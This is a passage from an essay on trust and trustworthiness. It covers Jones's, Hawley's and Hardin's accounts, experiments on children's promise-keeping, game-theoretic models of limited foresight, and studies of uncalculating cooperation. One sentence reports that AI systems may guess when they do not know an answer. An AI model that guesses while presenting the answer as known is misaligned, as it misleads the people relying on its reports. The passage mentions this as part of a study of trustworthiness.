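Jones could reply that she is asking what the concepts of trust and trustworthiness should capture in their core uses, between humans, and that this inquiry may lead us to revise how we talk. The handlers' attitude would then be a warm and well-founded reliance on an animal that anticipates behaviour. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, is more accommodating. He argues that speakers extend a root notion of trust to new contexts, so there are several forms of trust and no point in looking for a single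 attitude behind them all. This fits what the handlers say, but it doesn't settle whether a handler has good reason to think that the dog will stop at the kerb. The interviews are much better evidence of the handlers' attitude than of what the dog takes into account.

Some evidence suggests that the line between animals and humans may be less sharp than Jones's levels imply. Magnus cites experiments in which dogs helped their owners without a reward, though researchers have so far treated fully shared intentions as a human capacity. Guide dogs also sometimes lead their handlers to a place that interests only the dog, without any noticeable change in behaviour. Magnus thinks this might be deception, which would involve some awareness of what the handler can detect, but the handler may just not have been paying attention.

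Jones can appeal to her maturity condition for small children and add that they are still acquiring the capacity to respond to being counted on. Adults tell children that others are counting on them, hoping they will come to respond to this. Until they do, an adult who gives a child a task may be relying on the child, or may be trusting the child in order to encourage trustworthiness, which a separate section discusses.

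Another objection is that the trustee may not know about the trust. Baier allows for this, and it seems common. The other readers in a library don't know that a nervous visitor is counting on them to leave her alone. Jones can answer that trustworthiness is a disposition. She thinks Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by him, was probably trustworthy about the time, because he was obliging and would have treated their reliance as a reason had he known of it. On this reply, a trustee must be able to recognise dependence but need not be doing so at the time. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, goes further and denies that trust essentially involves believing the trustee to be responsive to one's reliance. If Nickel is right, it might still be appropriate to trust an agent that never notices anyone's dependence, and the argument against trusting it would have to rest on its competence.

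Responsiveness may also depend more on feeling than Jones's talk of reasons suggests. A toddler who brings his blanket to his crying father is responding to a need, apparently without thinking about anybody's plans. Jones can accept much of this. She thinks our openness to other people's dependence comes from sympathy, and that a trustworthy person may act from habit, without thinking "she is counting on me". The nephew can be trustworthy even if he fills the cat's bowl every morning without a thought for his aunt, so long as her dependence on him would register if he felt tempted to stay in bed.

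But sympathy without a theory of mind works best when the need can be seen or felt. The toddler can see the tears, and a guide dog can feel its handler stumble. The aunt is happy at the beach because she assumes that somebody is feeding the cat, so her nephew couldn't tell from her face or voice that she needs anything from him. To respond to her dependence, he has to remember what she believes and understand that she has planned her weekend around it.

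## Commitments and knowing one's own limits

The nephew may never picture his aunt at the beach, but he can remember telling her that he would feed the cat. Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on commitments like this one. In a 2014 paper, she proposed that we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it, and distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it.

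Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes Hawley's example of two armed strangers who meet in the desert in the Wild West, where nobody has committed to sparing anyone's life. If one shoots the other, he shows many vices, but Hawley does not count untrustworthiness among them. Similarly, a toddler who drops the house keys down a drain hasn't been untrustworthy if nobody gave him the keys to look after.

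In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Commitments can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role, and they differ from intentions. In a review of the book, also titled *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans gives the example of someone who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to leave the house. That person no longer intends to go but is still committed to going.

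Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness* adds that someone can be trustworthy whatever their motives for fulfilling their commitments. Jones did not count a nephew as trustworthy if he feeds his aunt's cat only because he is terrified of her. Hawley could count him as trustworthy, provided he also feeds the cat when he is sure his aunt won't find out. Ill will doesn't always justify distrust either. Hawley imagines an honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she really committed. Hawley need not distrust the campaigner, who wishes her ill but is honest about it.

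The definition of distrust seems to need a small change. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes Ethel, who is going on holiday and has offers from both Alice and Alistair to water her plants. She picks Alistair because he has had personal problems and the job would get him out of the house. Ethel believes that Alice has a commitment and doesn't rely on her, but she doesn't distrust her. The paper therefore adds that the truster doesn't rely on the person because she doubts whether she can. Under this definition, an aunt who turns down her nephew's offer distrusts him if her reason is that he never thinks ahead, but not if her reason is that he has exams.

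### What it takes to avoid unfulfilled commitments

Hawley's chapter *Obstacles to Being Trustworthy* describes how people can adjust either their commitments or their actions to be trustworthy. Doing so requires four things, which need quite different amounts of foresight.

One requirement for trust is control over whether to take on a new commitment. A boy who says yes to every adult lacks this control, however well he knows his limits. Saying no takes little foresight but some courage, and a junior employee may not be in a position to refuse.

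Insight into one's own competences takes more foresight. Before agreeing to feed the cat, the nephew has to predict whether he will get up on Sunday and whether he will still go if his friends suggest something he would rather do. He can predict both without knowing what happens to a cat that misses two meals.

People also need to recognize the commitments they already have. The nephew may think he has agreed to feed a cat, while his aunt thinks he has agreed to sleep at the house. If she has good reason to think so, he may have a commitment he doesn't know about. To notice it, he needs social knowledge, much like the awareness of being counted on that Jones describes.

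Finally, they need control over their actions. The nephew may know what he promised and be able to do it, but still stay in bed. Foresight helps here only indirectly, for instance by leading him to set an alarm.

### Short horizons and overcommitment

In a 2015 blog post, *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley observed that people first associate trustworthiness with honesty and good will, and urged them not to leave out knowledge. In her view, sincere people can become untrustworthy when enthusiasm leads them to take on more than they can manage.

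An agent with a short horizon can therefore be trustworthy. Suppose the nephew tells his aunt, "I can do the cat and the plants, but I wouldn't know what to do about the boiler." If he is right about the cat and the plants, he will keep his commitments. The heating engineer can forecast fuel savings for twenty years, but he may accept six jobs in a week that has room for four. He will then let two clients down because he failed to foresee his own performance.

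This weakens premise 3 of the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight. A truster can narrow the relevant effects by handing over less. On Hawley's account, the trustee can also narrow them by declining part of a task, because he then has no duty to foresee what that part involves. He must still foresee the side effects of whatever he accepts.

However, foresight of one's own performance partly depends on foresight about the world. To know that he couldn't cope with a burst pipe, the nephew must realise that pipes burst. If he agrees to "keep an eye on the house" because he imagines an uneventful weekend, he may take on too much even if he judges his own abilities accurately. He could protect himself with a cruder policy of agreeing only to things he has done before, which takes memory more than foresight. But this could still fail if conditions had changed, for example if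 he has only ever fed a cat with his mother there to remind him.

### Commitments that are hard to decline

People can't always refuse new commitments. Friendships and jobs bring what Hawley calls meta-commitments, commitments to take on further commitments later. A friend who has never promised to help with a house move may still have to agree when the time comes. Children have even less choice, because they become pupils and older siblings without anyone asking them. Someone with poor foresight may therefore have commitments beyond their competence without ever having misjudged that competence.

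Hawley also argues that poverty, poor health and social exclusion make it harder to be trustworthy, and that other people don't always see these obstacles. For example, a cleaner whose bus often doesn't come can't safely promise to arrive at eight, but a colleague with a car can. An employer who sees only the late arrivals may blame the cleaner's character.

Someone can avoid unfulfilled commitments by making hardly any. Hawley accepts this, and calls her account a negative one. But people who take on too few commitments can become bad friends, colleagues, parents or citizens, according to a University of St Andrews announcement of her book.

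A hypothetical example shows when this cost matters. Suppose a client has ten jobs to offer. An apprentice can do four and accepts only those four, while an experienced engineer can do eight but accepts all ten. Each finished job is worth $100 to the client, and each broken commitment costs her $150 because she has planned around it. If she can't find anyone else, the apprentice is worth $400 to her and the engineer $500 (8 × $100 − 2 × $150), so she does better with the engineer, although he is less trustworthy in Hawley's sense. The apprentice is the better choice if a broken commitment costs more than $200. He is also the better choice, whatever a broken commitment costs, if she can get the six jobs he declined done elsewhere at a value of $80 each, because her total is then $880, compared with at most $800 from the engineer. So an agent that knows its limits is most useful when its refusals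 leave the truster time to ask someone else.

### Whether children keep promises at a cost

If trustworthiness consists in keeping commitments, children's promises are a good test of how early it can begin. The evidence suggests that by about age five, children will give up something small to keep their word, and some do so at three.

In *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises*, Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) tested 278 German children aged three and five. In one experiment, an adult spilled shredded paper on a carpet, started cleaning it up with the child and then had to leave. Before going, she asked some of the children to promise to keep cleaning. A second adult then spent a minute trying to tempt the child away with a jingling marble track, and finally asked the child to play.

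Children who had promised held out longer. The difference was clear among five-year-olds but fell just short of statistical significance among three-year-olds (p = 0.055). Because the questions might have simply reminded the children about the cleaning, another experiment compared a promise with a reminder. The promise made a significant difference at both ages, though only just among three-year-olds (p = 0.048). While the second adult was tempting them, 21 of the 40 children who had promised mentioned the task, often saying they had to clean, compared with 6 of the 40 who had been reminded.

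Kanngiesser and colleagues also found that children who had merely said yes to "Could you maybe do it?" held out about as long as those who had promised. This fits Hawley's broad notion of commitment.

Winter and Tomasello (2024), in *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, gave children a harder test than cleaning a carpet with a friendly adult, by setting what they wanted against what they had agreed to. The 160 children, aged three and five, each had one marble left for a machine that dispensed two kinds of sticker. Each child chose a kind, and then one or three other children, shown in recordings made to look like a video call, chose the other. The experimenter suggested going along with the others' choice. She asked half of the participants to agree to this, but with the rest she just shrugged and moved on. She then left each child alone with the marble.

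The five-year-olds were more likely to choose the other children's stickers if they had agreed to. The agreement made no significant difference to the three-year-olds. Agreeing may have changed what the older children wanted, or they may have expected the others to find out when their stickers arrived. But a further result suggests that the children felt bound by the agreement. The machine always gave out the wrong stickers, and children who had broken an agreement complained about this less often than children who had followed their own preference without an agreement.

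Promises not to do something seem harder to keep. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite a study by Heyman and others in which promising reduced cheating in a game among Chinese five-year-olds but not four-year-olds. In another study they cite, 47% of three-year-olds lied after promising to tell the truth, compared with 50% who had only discussed truth-telling.

Promises don't reliably keep older children honest either. Kanngiesser, Sunderarajan and Woike (2024), in *Cheating and the effect of promises in Indian and German children*, gave 406 children aged seven to twelve a box containing 16 dice. In each of 15 rounds, the child secretly picked a position in the box, shook the box and reported the number on the die in that position. More points meant more prizes, and nobody could check the reports. Children could earn one or two points per dot, and in one condition they could get the double rate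 only if they promised to tell the truth.

Honest reports would average 52.5 dots over the 15 rounds. Indian children who took the double rate exceeded this by an average of 19.6 dots without a promise and 12.2 with one. German children exceeded it by about 9 dots either way. The experimenters could detect dishonesty only in group averages, so nobody knows how many children broke their promise, but some clearly did.

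The figures also bear on whether children control which commitments they take on. A child who expected to be tempted could have refused to promise and accepted the single rate. The prospect of having to keep their word apparently deterred very few. Of the children offered the promise, 10 of 108 in Germany and 1 of 99 in India took the single rate, almost exactly the same proportions as when there was no promise to make.

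It would be unfair to expect a nine-year-old to keep promises more reliably than adults, who also break them. *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* reports that between 61% and 98% of participants in an online labour market kept a promise that cost them money.

### Whether children see what they are promising

A child might keep a promise without understanding much about promising. In *Young children's understanding that promising guarantees performance* (2013), Lyon and Evans told 102 children aged three to six about pairs of characters. For example, one character said "I promise I'll put a toy in my box" and the other said only that she might. The children had to choose the box with the toy. At three, they took "will" to be stronger than "might", and at four they took "promise" to be stronger than "might" too. But three-year-olds trusted "will" more than "promise", and only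 the six-year-olds reliably trusted "promise" more. The youngest may just not have known the word "promise" well.

Older studies suggest more serious gaps in children's understanding of promises. Astington (1988), in *Children's understanding of the speech act of promising*, used stories in which speakers "promised" something outside their control. According to Lyon and Evans, most children didn't deny that such a prediction was a promise until they were 13. This could be a problem for Hawley's account, because people can't limit their commitments to what they're competent to do unless they can distinguish what they control from what they merely expect. Still, adults sometimes promise each other good weather, so the stories may partly test how strictly children use the word "promise".

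Lyon and Evans also describe a study by Mant and Perner, who found that children under nine thought breaking an agreement with another person was just as naughty as failing to do something one had merely said one would do. The children took broken agreements seriously, but the other person's reliance seemed to make no difference to their judgment. Lyon and Evans suggest that young children may even overestimate how binding words are.

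Children do better when they are personally involved. In another experiment by Kanngiesser and colleagues, a puppet kept stickers that the child had helped it to get. If the puppet had promised to share, a quarter of three-year-olds and half of five-year-olds mentioned the promise or the duty to share. No child did so if it hadn't promised. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025) told 66 children aged five and six that they would get a second treat only if both they and a partner left the first one alone. The children waited an average of 403 seconds if the partner promised to wait, and 229 if he said "I think I will eat this cookie". The comparison may exaggerate the promise's effect, since children who heard that remark had good reason to expect their partner to fail. Only 18 of the 66 lasted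 the full ten minutes, which suggests that waiting one minute beside a marble track is a modest test of self-control.

Children also gradually learn when breaking a promise is excusable. In *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise*, five-year-olds were more accepting of someone who broke a promise in order to help another person than of someone who broke it in order to play, while three-year-olds showed the reverse pattern.

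None of these experiments tests whether children know what they can deliver. In the first cleaning experiment, 33 of the 39 children in the promise group committed themselves only when the adult asked whether they could maybe do it, and she had chosen a task within their abilities. In the sticker experiment, 11 children refused to agree, 9 of them aged three. Refusing might seem to count in their favour on Hawley's account, since they avoided a commitment they would have been tempted to break, but they may have refused only because they wanted the other stickers.

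Children generally overestimate how well they will do at a task, especially when they are young, and preschoolers often continue to do so after realistic feedback. The agents who most need to decline commitments may therefore be among the least likely to. Some psychologists have suggested that overconfidence helps children learn, but *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* attributes the apparent benefit to how earlier researchers selected participants and to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by scores closer to the average.

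Adults also assess themselves poorly. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.32 between how well people thought they would do and how well they did, so their estimates accounted for about a tenth of the variation in performance. AI systems may guess when they don't know the answer, a related failing covered in the section on artificial agents.

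Adults can partly make up for a child's limited insight into his own abilities by choosing what to ask of him. If an aunt asks her nephew to promise only what he has already managed at home, she has judged his abilities for him, and he only has to remember his promise and keep it. This protects her, but not a neighbour who asks him the next day to look after two dogs and a baby, if he agrees to that too.

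## Concern for the future as a motive for keeping trust

A nephew who has little affection for his aunt and doesn't feel bound by his promises may still look after her house well because he wants her to ask him again. Russell Hardin based his "encapsulated interest" account of trust on this motive. By the definition in his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, the aunt trusts her nephew because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reasons to take her interests into account.

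Jones points out in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that the nephew only needs to serve the interests his aunt is counting on him to serve, since meddling in the rest would probably harm the relationship more than ignoring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the account may suit people who can predict little about each other's motives beyond where their self-interest lies. The aunt may not know how fond her nephew is of her, but she can see that he likes borrowing her car.

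To act on this motive, the nephew has to foresee his own gains and losses. He must see that there will be other weekends, that his aunt would find out about a party, and that she would then stop asking him. A toddler may have the good will that Baier requires, but if he can't picture next weekend, he can hardly be trustworthy on Hardin's account. The trustee also needs a stake in the relationship, which some AI systems may lack.

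### How patient the trustee must be

Economists study this motive with an experiment called the trust game. *The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner 2017) describes a version in which an investor has £100 and can pass any of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever she passes by four, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If she passes everything and he splits the £400, both do well. But a trustee who cares only about money and will never meet her again keeps it all, and an investor who foresees this keeps her £100. Repeating the game gives him a reason to share, because she can stop investing if he doesn't.

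An illustration with invented figures shows how strong this reason is. Suppose that each weekend of proper house-sitting is worth $40 to the nephew, in pay and use of the car. Holding a party would be worth $100, but his aunt would find out and never ask him again. Call the first amount *r* and the second *t*. The nephew's discount factor, δ, measures his patience: a dollar one round from now is worth δ dollars to him today. If the weekends continue indefinitely, honouring her trust every time is worth

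r + δr + δ²r + … = r / (1 − δ).

He honours her trust if this is at least *t*, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − r/t. In units of $40, r = 1 and t = 2.5, so the threshold is 0.6. He faces the same choice every weekend, so if he honours her trust once, he keeps honouring it.

The threshold applies to δ from one round to the next, so it matters how often the nephew and his aunt deal with each other. Suppose he discounts the future by 5% a month. If his aunt goes away every month, his δ is 0.95 and she can count on him. If she goes away once a year, it is only 0.54 (0.95 to the twelfth power), and he holds the party. A chance that the arrangement will end whatever he does also lowers δ. Secrecy raises the threshold. If his aunt has only an even chance of finding out about each party, he needs a δ of at least 0.75.

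The aunt therefore needs to know a good deal about what he stands to lose and how much he cares. A long history together would help, but Hardin's *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* treats such relationships as only one source of the knowledge on which people base trust.

### How far ahead the trustee must see

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later gains, whereas a short horizon excludes every gain beyond it. Suppose the nephew gives full weight to every gain he can foresee and ignores the rest. Let *H* be the number of weekends he can foresee, including the present one.

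| H | Honour trust throughout | Hold the party now | Honour trust now, hold the party in the last weekend he can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $100 | (same as holding it now) |
| 2 | $80 | $100 | $140 |
| 3 | $120 | $100 | $180 |

If he compares only two options, honouring trust throughout or holding the party now, he honours trust when Hr ≥ t, so his foresight must cover at least three weekends. That isn't very far, but a $1,000 temptation would require it to cover 25.

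If he can also plan the party for the last weekend he can see, he honours her trust now whenever H is two or more. By the next weekend, his horizon has moved on by a week, so he postpones the party again, and he never holds it as long as his horizon keeps moving.

However, a boy who sees only two weekends behaves well here because he always wrongly expects to hold the party next weekend. If he noticed this mistake, he would expect to behave next weekend too, value behaving on both weekends at $80, and hold the party now for $100. With correct forecasts of his own behaviour, he would hold it by the second weekend at the latest. A boy who sees three weekends would keep honouring her trust even with correct forecasts.

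The economist Philippe Jehiel has studied agents whose forecasts are short but correct. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives the example of an agent who can see only one step ahead. The agent can take 1 now and stop, or take nothing and continue. If he continues, he can either take 2 and then lose at least a half, or take nothing again and then collect 2. He knows from experience that he would take nothing at the second step, but from the first step he can't see why, because the reward is beyond his horizon. He treats the two possible outcomes there, 2 and −1, as equally likely, values continuing at a half, and takes the 1. With full foresight he would have got 2.

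Such forecasts can come from experience. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) models two players who take turns. Each considers a limited set of rules for predicting the next few moves and loses confidence in rules that don't fit what happens. The players also make occasional mistakes, and when these are rare enough, they almost always end up with correct forecasts. The mistakes help because they reveal what follows an action the player wouldn't otherwise take. Similarly, a nephew who has never let his aunt down may have little idea how she would react, but he might learn by forgetting to put the bins out once.

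A trustee can also make up for a short horizon by roughly estimating what a relationship is worth. Jehiel describes how chess programs, which can't search to the end of the game, search a few moves ahead and then score the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. The nephew could put a value on still being on good terms with his aunt at the end of the period he can see. If he values that at $20 or more, seeing two weekends is enough for him to honour her trust throughout, and at $60 or more he needs to see only the present one. He doesn't have to know what the good terms will bring him later. A child who has learned that staying on good terms with people tends to pay off might act much like someone who can see months ahead.

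### When both sides can see the end

More foresight sometimes makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose the aunt and her nephew both know that she will move away after ten weekends. In the tenth he would have nothing to lose by holding a party, so she won't give him the keys. But then he has nothing to lose in the ninth either, and she can foresee that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier weekend, so she never trusts him. Faulkner notes that this reasoning, called backward induction, removes the reason to cooperate even in a long relationship if the end is known.

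The nephew earns nothing in this case. If neither of them had seen the end coming, he would have earned $400 and she would have had ten weekends of good care. If he alone had seen it, he would have behaved for nine weekends, held a party in the tenth and made $460. So the unravelling requires foresight from the truster as well as the trustee. She could prevent it by promising him a $70 bonus after the tenth weekend if the house is in order. Good behaviour that weekend would then be worth $110 to him and a party $100, but he would have to trust her to pay.

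Much of the formal work on this problem uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can exploit the other. Suppose each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they repeat the game for a known number of rounds and reason by backward induction, both defect from the start.

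That conclusion requires a lot of reasoning about the other player's reasoning. *An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cao, 2021) shows that a rational player who can think through only *m* levels of rationality, counting his own as the first, must defect in the last *m* rounds. In the earlier rounds he may cooperate or not.

Another way to stop the unravelling is to follow a rule without treating the last round as special. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) considers players who cooperate until someone defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Players may depart from this rule, but only with the same probability at every point. In a two-round game with the payoffs above, defecting in the first round gains 1 but loses 3 in the second, while defecting in the second gains 1 with no later loss. A player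 who could choose when to defect would therefore wait until the second round, but one who must be equally likely to defect in either round loses on average by defecting, and so does best to follow the rule perfectly. In general, cooperation holds if the game is long enough relative to the temptation to defect.

The philosopher David Gauthier, whose view Faulkner discusses, gives a reason to become disposed to keep fair bargains. People with this disposition get more opportunities to cooperate, because others avoid those who would take advantage. Faulkner objects that this works only if others can recognise the disposition or already have reason to think it common. He compares exploiters to Viceroy butterflies, which blue jays could eat but avoid because they look like Monarchs, which are bad to eat.

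### Jehiel's result on limited foresight

Foresight on both sides can destroy cooperation, and *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) shows that, under particular assumptions, a lack of foresight can preserve it. The players repeat a game and discount later payoffs. Each acts on a forecast of a limited number of coming rounds, and one may see further than the other. How a player assesses later payoffs depends on a state of mind that varies at random. In equilibrium, each player's forecasts are correct after every possible history. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such players may cooperate in every round, and they can't end up defecting in every round.

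Jehiel's result that players with limited foresight can't always defect is surprising, because under standard assumptions permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated game however patient the players are. Nobody gains by cooperating with someone who will defect regardless. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) summarises the result more strongly, as showing that the players cooperate in all but the first few rounds of an infinitely repeated game.

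Patience may also matter differently under these assumptions. In the house-sitting example, more patience always made the nephew more dependable, but Jehiel (1998) suggests in *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* that players with a vague view of what lies beyond their horizon may sustain cooperation more easily when they are not too patient.

None of this makes short-sighted agents more trustworthy in general. An infinitely repeated game has no last round, so the result doesn't directly address the ten-weekend case. The result also concerns players who can punish exploitation by exploiting in return, whereas the aunt can only stop asking. The forecasts also have to be correct, which may be the hardest condition for an immature agent to meet.

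Other ways of simplifying the future can leave players worse off. In a three-move game in Jehiel's 2003 paper, player A can end the game or pass, then B can, then A again. With full foresight, A passes and B ends the game, which gives A 8/3 and B 2. Players who see one step ahead do the same. But suppose B knows only how often A passes on average, without distinguishing A's first move from A's last. A passes at the first and ends the game at the last, so B expects A to pass half the time and therefore passes. The game lasts longer because of B's crude prediction, but both players do worse, with A getting 2 and B getting 1. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, similarly finds much less scope for cooperation when players with one-period memories use simplified models of how others behave.

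Heller asks how short foresight could survive when seeing one step further than an opponent is often an advantage. In his model, players don't know at first how long a prisoner's dilemma will last, and those with more foresight find out earlier. A population in which some players look one step ahead and others three can be stable if players can sometimes, but not always, tell how far an opponent sees. Far-sighted players start defecting earlier, but they cooperate for an extra round with an opponent they know to be short-sighted, because they don't expect that opponent to defect so soon. With the payoffs above, the short-sighted player earns 5 over the last three rounds (4, then 0, then 1), while two far-sighted players who recognise each other earn only 3 each, so a player can do better by being visibly short-sighted. Rampal's *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022) also allows players to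 be unsure how far their opponents can see, in a wider class of finite games.

### What people do when they know the end

People don't follow backward induction very closely. Heller describes an experiment by Selten and Stoecker (1986) in which people played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. Once either player had defected, both almost always defected until the end.

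People who defect near the end seem to start thinking about the end only when it is a few rounds away. Heller cites findings by Johnson and others (2002) that suggest limited foresight is the main cause, and bargaining experiments in which people ignored opportunities more than a few steps ahead. But players who foresee the last round all along may also defect near the end. They may reason to a limited depth about each other, as in Cao's model. Or, as Kreps and others showed in 1982, they may cooperate until the last few rounds because the other player might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means copying the opponent's last move. We can't distinguish between these explanations by the timing of the defections.

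In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without being told how many there would be. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The paper's first version compared this with the backward-induction prediction for a known last round. A later version corrected the comparison, because players who don't know when a game ends can't reason back from its end. The result therefore doesn't show that the models would have kept cooperating if they had known which round was last.

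Future gain can't fully explain human cooperation either. Faulkner reports that people generally cooperate in the trust game even when they play it only once, with a stranger. The next section covers experiments on people who cooperate without calculating.

### Whether a trustee moved by future gain is trusted or only relied on

Several philosophers object that Hardin has described a kind of reliance rather than trust. Jones uses one of Hardin's own examples, from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, both profit from an arrangement to use army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return the money he has borrowed and denies that they had any arrangement. Jones argues that the officer's dependence never counted as a reason for Trifonov and only indicated what would be profitable. She therefore rules out self-interest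 as a motive for keeping trust, for the same reason she rules out fear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which the relationship doesn't end. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they don't know about the daydreams. He seems trustworthy on Hardin's account, although the women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that the account describes reliability rather than trustworthiness.

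For Hardin, the trusted person's taking the truster's interests into account is enough to separate trust from reliance on a clock. Faulkner quotes Hardin as saying that Kant's neighbours could have trusted Kant to walk past at eight only if he had been "having their interests at heart" when he decided to go. Kant didn't walk for their sake, but a nephew who feeds the cat to keep his aunt happy does take her interests into account, even if he does so for his own benefit. Lawrence Becker argued that trust of this kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power, but Farrell replies in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that this oversimplifies.

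The answer rebuts the charge that Hardin can't distinguish a trustee from a clock. It is less convincing as a reply to Jones, because Trifonov also took the officer's interests into account while he profited from doing so. Hardin could accept this and say that the officer's trust was well-grounded until his posting was about to end. That may be an acceptable description of many business relationships, but it leaves out what people usually want from a friend.

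How long the motive will last matters more to the aunt than the dispute about the word. If she knows only that her nephew wants to keep borrowing her car, she has good reason to leave him the keys this month, but much less reason to do so on the weekend before he buys a car of his own.

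## Whether people trust those who do not weigh consequences

A nephew who looks after the house because he wants to borrow the car again has to keep checking whether it is still worth it. Many people would feel safer with someone who never considered whether it was. If they are right, weighing consequences can make a person less trustworthy, which is a problem for an argument that trustworthiness requires foresight. Psychologists have tested whether people place more trust in those who do not weigh consequences, mostly in games played for small sums of money.

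### Why not looking at the cost can be reassuring

Some invented figures show why the aunt might care how her nephew decides. Suppose a weekend of proper care is worth $50 to her and a party costs her $1,000. On one weekend in ten, his friends want to use the house, and he would give in if he stopped to think how much fun it would be. If he always stops to think, a weekend is worth 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $1,000 = −$55 to her on average, so she is better off not asking him. If he turns his friends down without thinking, every weekend is worth $50. He misses the occasional party, but she wouldn't give him the keys otherwise. If a party cost her only $100, she would gain $35 a weekend on average even from a nephew who stops to think, and his way of deciding would matter much less.

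*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) cites a game-theoretic result that cooperating without looking at the costs and benefits can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behaviour.

### Helping without checking the cost

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in two experiments, reported in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before deciding. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and uncalculating cooperators were in fact more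 trustworthy.

One of these results, from the paper by Jordan and colleagues, has since failed to replicate. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues asked researchers to bet on which of 41 published online experiments would replicate, and then repeated 26 of them. They chose most of the 26 by the betting prices, but drew this one and one other at random. The replication had a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 in the original, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the original size. It found no significant effect, and its estimate was significantly smaller than the original.

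Holzmeister and colleagues picked one of Jordan and colleagues' two experiments at random and retested a single statistically significant result from it. The paper had made separate claims about how people behave when watched, whom observers trust, and who deserves that trust. A failure to replicate one result is a reason for more caution about the others, but it doesn't refute them.

Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested all three claims again in a much larger study, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*. They ran five experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of British participants. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data.

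In the first experiment, participants read about a trust game in which an investor had sent 10p to a trustee, who had kept the tripled sum. A potential helper with 10p of her own could then pay to give the investor 15p. She knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and she could check the exact price, which was always 5p. She was then the trustee in a second game, in which an observer could send her up to 10p, again tripled. Some observers could take into account whether she had checked the price, while others knew only whether she had helped.

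Of the potential helpers, 78% checked when observers couldn't see whether they had, compared with 69% when observers could. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 49% of what they received, compared with 44% for those who had, a highly significant difference. The evidence that observers trusted helpers who hadn't checked more was weaker. Observers sent them 63% of their money, compared with 61% for those who had checked. This difference was not significant, although a Bayesian analysis gave it some support. Among participants who answered at least seven of the eight comprehension questions correctly, the gap was wider (68% against 63%) and just reached significance.

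At these percentages, an observer got back £1.46 for every pound sent to a helper who hadn't checked the price and £1.31 for every pound sent to one who had. People who refused to help returned 64p per pound if they had checked and 47p if they hadn't. An observer could therefore learn something from whether a person had checked the price, but far more from whether she had helped.

### One's own costs and the effects on others

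Engeler and Raihani also tested what happens when people ignore a consequence for someone else, rather than the cost to themselves. In these experiments, participants knew that acting would cost them 5p, and they could check how much it would change the other player's earnings. Without checking, they knew only that the amount lay between 1p and 30p. Some participants could help the victim, while others could take some of the money away from the player who had kept it, as punishment.

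| What the person did | Sent by observers: not checked | Sent by observers: checked | Returned: not checked | Returned: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped (could check own cost) | 63% | 61% | 49% | 44% |
| Refused to help (could check own cost) | 29% | 30% | 16% | 21% |
| Punished (could check own cost) | 49% | 51% | 46% | 44% |
| Helped (could check benefit to victim) | 63% | 62% | 48% | 45% |
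| Refused to help (could check benefit to victim) | 30% | 32% | 17% | 25% |
| Punished (could check harm to target) | 46% | 48% | 38% | 40% |

Apart from the result for helpers who ignored their own costs, the table shows only one statistically significant difference between people who checked and people who didn't. People who refused to help returned more if they had first checked how much good they could have done, but this difference was not significant among the participants who understood the game best.

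The last row comes closest in the study to testing indifference to harm. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to prefer punishers who had found out how much they would hurt their target. Observers sent those punishers slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and a Bayesian analysis gave it only weak support. Punishers who had checked the harm did not return significantly more either, although only 410 people in that experiment punished at all. A punisher might also check because he wants the harm to be large, so observers may not know how to interpret the checking.

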